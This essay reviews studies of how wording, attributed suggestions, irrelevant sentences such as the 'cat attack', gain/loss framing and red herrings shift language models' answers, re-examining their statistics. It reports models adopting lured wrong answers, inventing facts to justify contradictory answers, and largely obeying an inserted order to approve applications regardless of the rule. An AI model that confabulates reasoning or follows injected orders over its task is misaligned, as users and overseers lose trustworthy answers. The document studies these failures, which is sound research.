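Attributing an answer to "a subject expert" changed the most answers in all four models, even more than attributing it to a source described as correct 90% of the time. The ranking of the other attributions varied between models. Qwen3-32B switched almost as often for a student as for an expert, although the student had only "guessed" while the expert "chose". Because the verbs differ, the comparison between expert and majority is cleaner than any comparison with the student.

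Some of this switching may be justified, since an expert's choice is evidence. The earlier calculation for a user who names Plan B extends to questions with more options. Suppose a solver gives its own answer a probability *p* of being correct and spreads the rest evenly over the other options. A source that is correct with probability *r*, and whose mistakes are also spread evenly, then names one of those other options. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the solver's answer against the named one become

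*p*(1 − *r*) / ((1 − *p*)*r*)

The odds fall below 1 exactly when *r* is greater than *p*, so the solver should switch only if the source's reliability exceeds the solver's confidence. A source that is correct 20% of the time should almost never change an answer, while one that is correct 90% of the time should change any answer held with less than 90% confidence.

Gemma's rates came closest to this pattern, rising from 1.3% to 58.6% as the stated reliability increased. Claude's rate also rose, but only at 90%. Qwen switched on about 27% of questions at every stated reliability, so it wasn't using the source's reliability. GPT-5.4's rate also changed little, but was much lower. A low, steady rate would be reasonable if GPT-5.4 was very confident in its correct answers, but Ravikiran and Vohra didn't measure confidence.

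In the versions with a correct option, the models were right in 49.9% of valid replies with the filler sentence and in 84.9% when the expert named the correct option. When the expert named a wrong option, they chose it in 52.4%. Together with the 41% lure rate, these figures imply that models which had started with a wrong answer took the expert's option roughly two-thirds of the time, whether the expert was right or wrong. These models had little ability to tell a good tip from a bad one. Models resisted more when their own answer had been correct, probably because they were surer of it.

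The smallest rates in the table may be noise. Ravikiran and Vohra could have calculated a noise floor from the replies to the filler version, but did not. Noise is unlikely to explain the expert's effect, because random changes would be spread over all the wrong options.

Lure rates also varied between languages. Averaged over the four named sources, Claude's rate was 3.8% in English and 5.1% in Hindi, but between 20% and 24% in Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. Gemma's rate was 9.7% in English and 35.7% in Bengali. GPT-5.4's rate was lower in Hindi (5.2%) than in English (11.2%). The questions in different languages are not translations of one another, so some sets may be harder, and models are easier to sway on questions that are hard for them. The overall figures for Claude, Gemma and Qwen overstate their lure rates in English.

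None of these versions presents the wrong option as the user's belief. A remark such as "I think it's Plan B" would also bring in any tendency the model has to agree with the user. Ravikiran and Vohra cite four studies from 2023 to 2025 in which models followed users' beliefs or other social cues against the evidence in the task. Their own results show how models respond to a third party, so the 41% is not a rate of agreement with users.

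It is also uncertain how far the results apply to models that reason before answering. Reasoning could let a model check the suggested answer against its own working. It would also change which questions the model answers correctly, and so which ones count towards the lure rate. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) compared a Qwen and a Hunyuan model with reasoning on and off, before adding any extra information to the questions. In both models, reasoning made some correct answers wrong but corrected more wrong ones. With reasoning on, the correctly answered questions would include harder ones that the model could not have answered directly, and a lure might work better or worse on those.

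### A bare suggestion to a reasoning model

Rajeev and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1 and a smaller model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, whose developers had trained it on R1's outputs. They drew 225 mathematics problems from nine sources and added one of three sentences to the end of each:

- a general remark: "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments."
- an unrelated fact: "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives."
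- a question suggesting a number: "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

Only the question about 175 suggests a wrong answer, and it does so weakly, because it doesn't claim that 175 is correct or attribute it to an expert, a majority or the user. The remark about savings and the fact about cats suggest no answer, so they show the effect of adding a sentence without a lure, although the remark does contain a number.

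Each model answered every version six times. Rajeev and colleagues report error rates as multiples of the rate on the unaltered problems. The percentages below are those multiples times the baseline rate, which was 1.5% for R1 and works out at about 2.8% for the smaller model.

| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| General remark | 2.6% (1.7 times) | 5.5% (1.94 times) |
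| Cat fact | 1.5% (1.0 times) | 3.5% (1.24 times) |
| Suggested number | 3.0% (2.0 times) | 3.5% (1.24 times) |
| Any of the three | 4.5% (3.0 times) | 8.0% (2.83 times) |

For R1, the suggested number doubled the error rate while the cat fact had no effect, which fits the idea that a suggested answer does more harm than an irrelevant sentence. In the smaller model, the suggested number and the cat fact were equally harmful, and the general remark did the most harm. Rajeev and colleagues write that the suggested number was the most effective sentence in all models, but their figures support this only for R1. All of these differences rest on few errors. In a single pass through 225 problems, a rise from 1.5% to 3% means about seven wrong answers instead of three or four.

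The paper became known for two larger claims in its abstract. One is that the cat fact more than doubles a model's chance of a wrong answer, which the results for R1 and the smaller model don't support. The other is that the sentences increase the chance of an error by more than 300%. The Decoder's *"Cat attack" on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* repeated that number in a subheading, but its text gives the underlying rise as 1.5% to 4.5%, which is a tripling, or an increase of 200%.

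Even the tripling is hard to interpret, because a problem counts as an error if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, which gives the model three chances to fail. If the baseline is the error rate of a single run, and errors in different runs are independent, three runs with nothing added would include at least one error on 1 − 0.985³ = 4.4% of problems. The same calculation gives 8.2% for the smaller model. The reported rates are almost the same, at 4.5% and 8.0%. But a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems, which would make the chance figures lower, so the sentences may still have had a real combined effect. The separate results for each sentence avoid this problem and are better evidence.

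Rajeev and colleagues counted wrong answers of any kind, so their results don't show how often models gave the suggested wrong answer. One of their examples suggests that counting only exact matches would also have missed some of the effect. In the problem, Jim and Bob together weigh 200 pounds, and Bob's weight minus three times Jim's is a quarter of Bob's weight. Jim must therefore weigh a quarter as much as Bob, so Bob weighs 160 pounds. According to the paper, suggesting 175 changed the answer of DeepSeek V3, a model that does not reason at length, from 171.43 to 160, which would be a correction. But the paper's other two examples give the correct answer first, so these numbers are probably in the wrong order. If so, the suggestion moved the model's answer from 160 most of the way to 175, but the model never answered 175. With numerical answers, researchers would need to measure movement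 towards the suggested answer as well as exact matches.

Rajeev and colleagues chose these three sentences because similar ones had caused errors in earlier trials, so an irrelevant sentence picked at random would probably have less effect. Counts of such errors can also be too high. In the earlier trials, only about half of R1's apparent failures were genuine. When people checked the altered problems that R1 had apparently failed, about 60% still had their original meaning, and R1's answer was wrong in about 80% of those.

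The added sentences made responses longer more often than they changed whether the answer was correct. The table gives the share of responses that were at least 1.5, 2 or 4 times as long as the response to the original problem. It includes two OpenAI models for which Rajeev and colleagues did not report error rates.

| Model | Over 1.5 times | Over 2 times | Over 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 26.4% | 9.9% | 1.3% |
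| OpenAI o3-mini | 16.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28.0% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.2% | 32.5% | 15.3% |

Longer responses cost more and take more time, even when the final answer is right. But length also varies between runs of the same prompt, so some of these responses might have been longer anyway. Estimating how many would require a second run of the unaltered problems.

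Rajeev and colleagues revised the paper in July 2025. According to *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, a summary by the AI software company Weights & Biases, the newer version used 1,000 grade-school arithmetic problems and more models, some of which became up to 700% more likely to answer wrongly. Sentences that suggested a number again did the most harm. If a model rarely fails on the original problems, even a 700% increase can mean only a few errors.

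R1, o1 and o3-mini are early reasoning models, so we can't assume that models released in 2026 have similar error rates. Ravikiran and Vohra's audit covers newer models, but with reasoning turned off. Wang and colleagues say that larger commercial models and models that reason before answering still need to be tested on *MisleadQA*.

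## Do contrastive wordings change the answer to the same question?

Contrastive wording can change a model's answer, and the clearest recent evidence comes from requests for advice. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven models for recommendations, quoting either the chance of success or the equivalent chance of failure. The recommendation changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases. In contrast, Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, found almost no change when they added an emotional story to decisions governed by a written rule.

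### "More", "less" and "equal"

A comparative word in the prompt, such as "more", can draw a model toward that answer, because the word may also be one of the possible answers. Shafiei and colleagues had six models judge whether a second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first person's. They put these arithmetic comparisons in seven wordings: one neutral, and six with "more", "less" or "equal" in a question or a remark. Each wording came at either the beginning or the end of the prompt.

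To see which way the errors went, they calculated a separate error rate for each answer *y*:

directional error(*y*) = (questions where the model wrongly answers *y*) / (questions where *y* is wrong)

The correct answer is "more" in 87 of the 300 comparisons, so a model can wrongly say "more" in the other 213. With the neutral wording, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made this error in 26% of those 213 comparisons and the small Qwen2.5-3B in 93%. Most of the models leaned towards "more" even with this wording, so the effect of a contrastive word is the change from this baseline.

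Adding "more" to the prompt made most models wrongly answer "more" more often, and adding "less" had the same effect for "less". Adding "equal" had the largest effect. Models rarely gave "equal" as a wrong answer under the neutral wording, but did so in up to 94% of possible cases when the prompt contained the word. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed at or below 55% under every wording except the remark containing "equal", while the smaller models often passed 90%. Describing one of the people by gender or race, which leaves the sums unchanged, usually strengthened or reversed the shift in answers.

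The results for "equal" are also the easiest to interpret. One of the sample questions asks whether Person A spent more, but the scored answer describes Person B relative to Person A. A model that correctly answered "more", meaning that Person A spent more, might therefore be marked wrong. This confusion can't explain the effect of "equal", because the word means the same thing whichever person it describes.

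These results come from one-word answers. The drift shrank when Shafiei and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning in free text, but it sometimes persisted or returned when the reasoning had to follow a fixed JSON format. The prompt told these models to reason, so the improvement may differ for models that reason by default.

### Reversed comparisons

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, using pairs of questions with opposite answers. In one pair, the first question is whether Lota, Chile, has a larger area than Buffalo, New York, and the second is whether Buffalo has a larger area than Lota. A model that answers "yes" to both contradicts itself, whatever the true areas are.

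They wrote 7,400 such pairs about places, people, books, films and similar subjects, and each model answered every question ten times with written reasoning. A pair counted as contradictory only if it passed three tests:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned towards "yes" or "no" across the whole group of similar questions.
- The less accurate answers went in the direction of that lean.

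For example, a model that generally leans towards "yes" would qualify if it answered "yes" in all ten runs of one question and at least five of the other, so occasional slips don't count.

| Model | Thinking mode | Contradictory pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Off | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | No | 12.4% |
| ChatGPT-4o | No | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | No | 4.9% |
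| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | On, up to 64,000 tokens | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 5.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | On, up to 1,024 tokens | 3.2% |

Turning on thinking reduced contradictions in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but raising the thinking budget then more than doubled them. Arcuschin and colleagues found that with the smaller budget, the model sometimes declined to answer for lack of information, where with the larger budget it invented reasons for "yes" or "no". This can explain only part of the increase, because the model contradicted itself on 551 pairs with the larger budget and had declined at least once on only 104 of those with the smaller one. The remaining 447 are still almost twice the total of about 237 with the smaller budget.

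The kind of contradiction also changed. Of 45 pairs that Arcuschin and colleagues inspected from Claude with thinking off, 84% included cases where the model gave the same reasoning for both questions but failed to reverse its yes or no. With the smaller thinking budget, 29% of 17 inspected pairs included this error, while 76% included cases where the model changed the facts between questions. In one pair, which asked which of two films came out later, Claude answered "yes" almost every time to both versions and changed one film's release date to support the answer. Further checks showed that the model lacked knowledge of that film's release date.

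Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that models often settle on an answer and then write reasoning to support it, but they acknowledge that the new wording may instead lead the model to recall different facts and so give a different answer. They also say that many of the contradictory pairs are ambiguous. These rates come from an early version of the paper, and clearer questions about better-known subjects would probably give lower rates. The rates show how models behave when they are unsure of the facts, whereas Shafiei and colleagues put every number the model needed into the prompt.

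### The chance of success and the chance of failure

Zhang, Cui and their co-authors wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, education or careers, and legal or consumer rights. Each described someone considering a serious step, such as a treatment or an investment, and gave the chance of a good outcome as 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. The gain version might mention an 80% chance of success, and the loss version a 20% chance of not succeeding. Models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" at temperature zero.

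| Model | Recommendations that changed category |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% |

Answers reversed directly between "yes" and "no" in 0.63% of cases, and 98.1% of the changes moved into or out of "uncertain". The loss version made the advice more negative in at least 92% of the 2,153 changes. Of these changes, 1,301 went from "uncertain" in the gain version to "no" in the loss version, and 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". The loss version also raised the risk scores the models gave, most of all when the chance of success was 20%.

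A further test had three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) answer 32 of the scenarios three times per version, to check whether the result depended on the fixed templates or on ordinary variation between runs. The recommendation changed between versions in 36.8% of comparisons with the original templates and in 34.2% with conversational paraphrases. Repeating the same paraphrased version changed it in only 7.1% of comparisons, so random variation explains little of the effect.

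The three models' rates varied widely around that average. With the paraphrases, GPT-4o-mini changed category in 56.5% of comparisons, Claude in 32.0% and Gemini in 14.1%. Claude had changed category less often than Gemini in the main test, so a ranking of models from one set of scenarios may not hold for another.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can both reason before answering, and each changed about a third of its recommendations in the main test. The results don't compare either model with reasoning on and off, so it is unclear whether reasoning helped. The scenarios also have no agreed correct answer. A user who quotes the chance of failure may be hinting at a worry, as the conversational-relevance objection suggests, and a more cautious reply could then be reasonable.

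When the prompt stated both probabilities, the rate of changed answers fell to 6.7%, about the same as when a prompt is simply repeated. Part of this drop is expected, because stating both probabilities makes the gain and loss versions almost the same text. Telling the models to work out both probabilities reduced the rate only to 22.8%, even though this takes a single subtraction from 100.

### A question that already contains an answer

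Because those scenarios have no correct answer, they can't show whether a wording makes advice worse. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, used cases from law, medicine and finance for which specialists had fixed the answer. In one, a customer wants to sue a national chain whose local shop has closed, and the model must decide which area of law the problem belongs to. The correct category is "courts", and a tempting wrong one is "consumer". The framing enters at one of three levels:

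- **Root:** the question itself names a category ("Is this a consumer question?").
- **Propositional:** a reason follows the question ("based on the user's dissatisfaction with a store…").
- **Global:** a reason comes first, and the question then names a category.

Nine open-weight models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters answered directly, without reasoning. On multiple-choice questions, they scored 55% to 62% with a neutral question and 70% to 90% when the question favoured the correct category. The root level shows how much depends on the name alone:

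| Model | Question names the correct category | Question names a wrong category |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 61.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.5% | 29.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.6% | 47.7% |

The smaller models did better than larger models from the same family when the question named the correct category and much worse when it named a wrong one. We would expect this if the smaller models tend to agree with whatever category the question names.

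Adding a misleading reason to a question that already named a wrong category did not lower accuracy further in eight of the nine models, which scored slightly higher at the global level (with the reason) than at the root level (without it). At the propositional level, accuracy with misleading reasons was 67% to 85%, higher than with a neutral question. However, the question in the published example for that level still names the correct category, "courts". If the other items do too, the high scores may be due more to naming the right answer than to any resistance to bad reasons.

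Kim and colleagues also counted how often a model answered every version of a case correctly. On yes-or-no questions, no model did this for any case. This is weak evidence of inconsistency, because each case had about 63 such questions and the models averaged only 52% to 61% on them, when guessing would give 50%. The multiple-choice results are more informative about consistency. The best model averaged about 60% on single questions but answered every version correctly in only 35% of cases.

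### "Should" and "should not"

Some of the yes-or-no questions in *Framing QA* were negative, such as "This is not a courts question, correct?" In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) examined negation in ethical decisions, including whether to steal to pay for medical care. They asked 23 models whether they agreed with a proposal worded in one of four ways: "should do the action", "should not do the action", "the goal even if the action", and "not the goal if the action". A model counted as endorsing the action if it agreed with a positive wording or disagreed with a negative one.

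Their index for a scenario is the gap between the highest and lowest endorsement rates across the four patterns:

index = max *P*(*f*) − min *P*(*f*)

*P*(*f*) is the share of 30 runs that endorsed the action under pattern *f*. The index is 0 if the wording makes no difference and 1 if one pattern always produces endorsement and another never does. The index averaged 0.52 over all models and scenarios, ranging from 0.00 for Gemini 3 Flash to 1.00 for the small open-weight OLMo-3 7B.

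The audit includes two pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning variants. Reasoning lowered the average index of Grok 4.1 from 0.48 to 0.23, and the gain in the other pair was smaller. Grok's average also hides a large deterioration on questions about war:

| Domain | Grok 4.1, non-reasoning | Grok 4.1, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Medical | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Education | 0.50 | 0.00 |
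| Business | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Science | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| War | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| Law | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Each domain has only two scenarios, and the variants may differ in more than reasoning, as Elkins and Chun note. The table is therefore weak evidence about war in particular, but it shows that the average can improve without an improvement on every kind of question.

The index has a more basic problem. Elkins and Chun treat disagreeing with "they should not do it" as equivalent to agreeing with "they should do it". But someone who thinks an action is optional can consistently reject both statements. A model that always answered this way would score 1, the worst possible result, without contradicting itself.

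The same ambiguity affects Elkins and Chun's explanation of the results for small open-weight models, which disagreed with "should" proposals 71% of the time and with "should not" proposals 80% of the time. They suggest that the models react to the action and overlook the word "not". That would produce similar rates for both wordings, but so would a habit of disagreeing or a belief that many of the actions are optional. Letting models answer "neither" would help to distinguish these explanations.

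### Emotional stories and written rules

The same two researchers found very different behaviour when a written rule settled the decision. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins gave eight models nine cases about grade appeals, loans and emergency triage. In one case, a mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672, below the required 680, so the correct decision is to refuse. They added either a moving account of the applicant's hardship or a neutral passage of nearly the same length, such as one about a botanical garden. The hardship story is a looser kind of framing than wording a question with "more" or "less", because it changes the emotional tone without setting up an explicit contrast.

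Each version ran 20 times. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of favourable decisions when the story replaced the neutral passage.

| Test | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main test, eight models | −0.1 | −1.7 to +1.4 |
| No instruction to ignore the story | +1.0 | −2.5 to +4.6 |
| Story placed among the case facts, no rule against using it | +2.4 | −1.1 to +5.8 |
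| Five immigration cases | +0.8 | +0.4 to +1.1 |
| Reasoning models (o3-mini and DeepSeek R1) | −1.4 | −9.3 to +6.5 |

Chun and Elkins treated any change smaller than 3 points as negligible. The main result is negligible by that standard, because its whole interval lies within the limit. Decisions differed in 2.9% of matched pairs, with nearly equal numbers moving in each direction, as random variation would produce. The immigration result is distinguishable from zero but very small.

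When Chun and Elkins changed a fact that mattered, such as raising the credit score from 672 to 700, the models responded correctly 82.2% of the time, so they weren't giving the same decision whatever the prompt contained. Most failures came from two grade appeals that required a judgement about documents.

The evidence for reasoning models is much weaker. Only 581 of the 720 planned responses were usable, and the missing 19% could bias the result if the story made failures more or less likely. Chun and Elkins detected no effect in o3-mini and R1, but the interval includes both a fall of 9 points and a rise of 6, so they can't rule out an effect well above their own 3-point limit. R1's written reasoning is at least consistent with the main result. Whenever the prompt contained the emotional story, R1 wrote that it was irrelevant before applying the rule.

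### The unstated contrast in a "why" question

Sometimes a contrast should change the answer. Suppose someone asks why the office in the printing example chose Plan A. If they mean "rather than Plan B", the answer is that Plan A costs £6 less for 600 pages. If they mean "rather than having no printing plan", the answer is that the office needs to print. Philosophers call Q the foil in questions of the form "why P rather than Q".

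Most people leave the foil unsaid. In a well-known story, someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and he replied, "Because that's where the money is." He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed at all.

Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, tested how people and models infer the unstated alternative, or foil, behind a "why" question. They wrote 15 short scenes, including several in which Sally opens a window in a hot room. Participants chose among three readings of a question such as "Why did Sally open the window?" Other participants said what they expected to happen next, which alternative was most similar to the actual event, or what could have happened instead. Judgments of what could have happened instead predicted the chosen foil best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with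 0.62 for similarity and 0.58 for prior expectations. People seem to look for the alternative that the questioner would have found less surprising once they know what happened.

Four models answered the same questions with a single letter, 50 times per scene. Llama-3.1-70B's most frequent choice matched the most frequent human choice in 12 of the 15 scenes, GPT-5.2's in 10, Mistral-7B's in 6 and Qwen2.5-7B's in 5. Choosing at random among the three options would match about 5 scenes on average, so the two small models showed little sign of recovering the intended contrast. Llama and GPT-5.2 often did recover it, but 15 scenes are too few to show that one is better than the other.

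Besch and Gerstenberg did not let the models reason, and they suggest trying that next. For now, they recommend that chatbot users state the foil, the alternative they have in mind. Adding "rather than Plan B" to a "why" question gives the model information that it needs and might otherwise guess wrongly.

### Rules, arithmetic and open choices

The effect was close to zero where a written rule fixed the answer, and large where nothing did. Having a correct answer isn't enough to protect a model from the wording, since arithmetic comparisons have correct answers too, and the models tested on them drifted heavily towards "more", "less" or "equal". Applying a written rule can also involve a comparison, such as checking whether 672 is below 680, but this is often easier than adding up two people's spending.

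The difference may lie partly in the wording, since "equal" was one of the answers the model could give, while a story about hardship contains no decision. When Chun and Elkins inserted an order to approve regardless into the same rule-based cases, the effect was far larger, with approvals rising from 33.8% to 84.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed, but the other seven models largely complied. This is a different kind of failure, because an order is not an irrelevant detail and a model may have been trained to obey it. Still, it shows that the written rule alone didn't determine the decision.

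Chun and Elkins also varied how clear the rule was. With unusual thresholds, such as a credit score of 723, the story changed nothing for any combination of model and case, so the models probably had not just memorised common cut-offs. When an academic case depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress", the story raised favourable decisions by 8.2 points. The interval runs from −1.5 to +17.9, so this may be chance, but the direction is consistent with vague rules leaving more room for wording to matter. A stronger test would give the same models the same gain and loss wordings, with and without a clear threshold.

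## How much accuracy does a plausible but irrelevant passage cost?

Adding a plausible but irrelevant passage to Akimitsu's graduate economics problems lowered the accuracy of 38 language models by an average of 12.3 percentage points. The two strongest models in *QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lost less than two points on logic puzzles with 20 irrelevant rules. The difference probably depends on how easily a model can separate the added material from the problem, although the two experiments also differ in subject, difficulty and settings.

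*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* began research on this question with school arithmetic. It took 100 fairly easy problems and created 58,052 versions of them, each with one irrelevant sentence added. One problem says that Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and asks how old Jessica is. The added sentence compares the age of Claire's father with Jessica's twenty years ago, which doesn't change the answer, 24. With basic prompts, the two OpenAI models tested answered every version correctly for at most 18% of the problems they could solve without the added sentence. This is a strict standard, because a single wrong answer counts as a failure on the whole problem.

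Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, drew a broader conclusion from a similar test called GSM-NoOp. They added a clause to school arithmetic problems that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. Their models included two early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview. They concluded that language models are not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate solution steps from their training data, where problems contain only the necessary information. The result does not establish this, because the 65% fall was the largest rather than a typical one, and irrelevant information also lowers the accuracy of people, who can reason. The 2023 paper cites psychology experiments that found this effect in children and some adults.

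### Sixty economics problems in four versions

Akimitsu's 60 problems cover topics such as monopoly, labour supply and signalling. Each takes several steps, and the first is often to decide what kind of situation the problem describes, for example whether a budget limit binds or whether the best choice is to buy none of a good. A solver who gets this wrong will reach a wrong answer even if the later arithmetic is correct. Akimitsu therefore expected economics to be a sensitive test, since an irrelevant passage can lead a solver to misjudge the situation before doing any arithmetic.

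Akimitsu tested four versions of each problem, with and without a red herring, and with and without the added sentence "Provide a complete explanation." Five runs of each version on 38 models made 45,600 planned responses, of which 45,402 were scored. The other 198 hit an output limit or failed for technical reasons, and were spread evenly over the four versions.

| | No explanation requested | Explanation requested |
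|---|---|---|
| Clean problem | 55.2% | 62.2% |
| With red herring | 43.6% | 49.1% |
| Loss (points) | 11.6 | 13.1 |

To separate the two effects, Akimitsu fitted the equation

*y* = β₁*d* + β₂*e* + β₃*de* + γₘ + α_q + ε

where *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *d* is 1 when the red herring is present, and *e* is 1 when the prompt requests an explanation. The terms γₘ and α_q allow for differences in ability between models and in difficulty between problems, and ε is the remaining error. The coefficient β₃ measures whether the request for an explanation changes the damage. It came out at −0.014 with a standard error of 0.013, so there is no sign that writing out the steps helped the models to notice and discard the irrelevant passage. Requesting an explanation improved accuracy by about 6 points on average, but it did so with and without the red herring.

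Without the β₃ term, the estimated effect of the red herring is −0.123 (95% interval: −0.176 to −0.076). Accuracy fell from 58.7% to 46.4%, so the models gave about a fifth fewer correct answers. Akimitsu describes the drop as roughly a quarter, but that figure comes from dividing it by 52.5%, the average accuracy across versions with and without the red herring.

Of the 38 models, 37 were less accurate with the red herring, and the most affected model lost 27.3 points. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4, improved by 0.2 points, well within the margin of error. A model's accuracy on the clean problems did not correlate with its loss, and the strongest models lost between 2 and 23 points. All the models also made mistakes on the clean problems, where the highest accuracy was 83.4%.

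### Models that reason by default

The models that reason by default were much more accurate than the others, but the red herring lowered their accuracy by nearly as many points. The last column below gives each group's loss as a share of its correct answers on the clean problems.

| Default behaviour | Models | Clean | With red herring | Loss (points) | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
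| Reasons | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
| Can reason, but does not | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
| Has no reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

These results are too imprecise to establish Akimitsu's claim that reasoning ability "confers no protection". After adjustment for model and problem, models with no reasoning mode lost 2.6 points more than those that reason by default, with a standard error of 3.0. The 95% interval therefore runs from the non-reasoning models losing about 3 points less to their losing almost 9 points more. Akimitsu acknowledges in the text that failing to detect a difference doesn't show that the groups are alike.

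The shares in the last column suggest that the reasoning models are somewhat protected. They lost 17% of the answers they would otherwise have got right, while the models with no reasoning mode lost 31%. We compare shares because the reasoning models had more correct answers to lose. These figures are averages, and a different choice of models in each group could change the comparison.

The labels "reasoning" and "non-reasoning" are also only approximate. A model that produces no separate reasoning text can still work through a problem in its visible reply, as the Claude Opus models did. When the prompt didn't ask for an explanation, 58% of replies included one anyway. Many responses from "non-reasoning" models therefore contained some written reasoning, which would make the groups look more alike than if one group had answered without any working.

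### Coherent explanations of wrong answers

When the prompt asked for an explanation, the red herring lowered the share of responses with reasoning equivalent to the worked solution from 57.9% to 45.9%. Correct answers fell by almost the same amount, so the errors seem to come from taking the wrong approach rather than from slips at the end. The red herring barely changed how often the final answer followed from the reasoning shown (85.9% without it, 84.6% with it) or how often responses included an explanation (about 93%).

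A reader who checks only whether an explanation is complete and consistent would therefore miss most of these errors. Response length is no better a warning sign, because the models used about as many tokens with the red herring as without it, and they answered about 12% faster with it when the prompt didn't request an explanation. By contrast, the sentences that Rajeev and colleagues added to mathematics problems made some responses much longer.

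Reasoning models became slightly less consistent with the red herring, while models with no reasoning mode became slightly more consistent. Akimitsu scored each set of five runs as

consistency = (5 − *a*) / 5

where *a* is the number of times the answer changed from one run to the next. The red herring lowered this score by 0.015 for models that reason by default and raised it by 0.017 for models with no reasoning mode. The difference between the groups is statistically clear but small. It amounts to about one extra change of answer in every 13 sets of five runs for the reasoning models, and one fewer in every 12 for the others.

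Akimitsu takes this to mean that, when they fail, models without reasoning settle on one wrong answer while reasoning models vary their answers. The score supports this reading only indirectly, because it counts repeated correct answers the same as repeated wrong ones. The temperature setting could also explain part of the difference. Setting it to zero had no effect on some of the reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek R1, which still chose words partly at random. If a red herring lowers such a model's chance of a correct answer from 95% to 70%, its answers will vary more between runs. A model that always chooses the most likely word may give the same correct answer five times both with and without the red herring, or switch to the same wrong answer five times.

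### Problems that the models rated as easy

In separate requests, Akimitsu asked the models to rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. The red herring lowered accuracy most on problems whose clean version a model had rated as easy.

| Model's rating of the clean problem | Clean | With red herring | Loss (points) | Never solved when clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 4.0 | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 | 14.2% |
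| 4.2 to 6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 | 12.8% |
| 6.6 to 7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 | 20.4% |
| 7.6 to 9.5 | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 | 42.3% |

Part of this pattern arises because a red herring cannot lower a score that is already zero. The last column gives the share of cases in which a model failed the clean problem on all ten attempts, and these cases are three times as common among the problems rated hardest as among those rated easiest. With all cases included, the loss shrank by 1.8 points for each extra point of rated difficulty. When Akimitsu left out the problems that a model had never solved, the figure fell to 1.35 points and was no longer significant at the 5% level. It fell to 0.9 points when he kept only problems that the model had solved at least half the time.

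The same exclusions raised the average loss from 12.6 points to 17.1 and then 21.4, but these larger figures may overstate the loss. Akimitsu selected the problems based on the clean runs and then used the same runs as the baseline. Some problems would have passed because the model was lucky, and accuracy on them would have fallen in new runs even with nothing added. Selecting the problems with one set of clean runs and measuring the loss against another would give a fairer estimate.

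The models also rated problems with a red herring as slightly easier. The paper's title, *Wrong and More Confident*, comes from this finding, but the average change was only 0.18 points on the ten-point scale (*p* = 0.07). Difficulty ratings also don't measure confidence in an answer, particularly when the model rates a problem without attempting it.

### How reliable the economics result is

The paper is a preprint by a single author, and the problems are not public. Keeping them private means models can't have learned the answers from a published copy, but it also prevents most readers from judging whether each added passage was irrelevant. The paper doesn't mention a second economist checking the passages. Other researchers can request the problems if they agree not to publish them or train models on them. The grading rules, analysis code and full results are public.

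Another language model, Grok 4.3, graded most of the responses using the verified answers and worked solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded a sample of 2,634 responses and agreed with Grok on 97.6% of them. In most of the disagreements, Gemini accepted an answer that Grok had rejected, but the estimated loss on that sample barely changed, from 15.0 points with Grok's grades to 15.2 with Gemini's. Both graders used the same answer key, so their agreement can't reveal an error in it.

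A simple rule graded 7,434 of the responses by comparing their short answers with the key. The red herring lowered accuracy by 21.0 points on these responses, compared with 10.3 points on those graded by a model. Leniency or other grading errors by the judge model therefore didn't create the effect. But the two groups of responses differ in more than the grading method, and the size of the gap suggests that the loss depends heavily on the kind of answer a problem requires.

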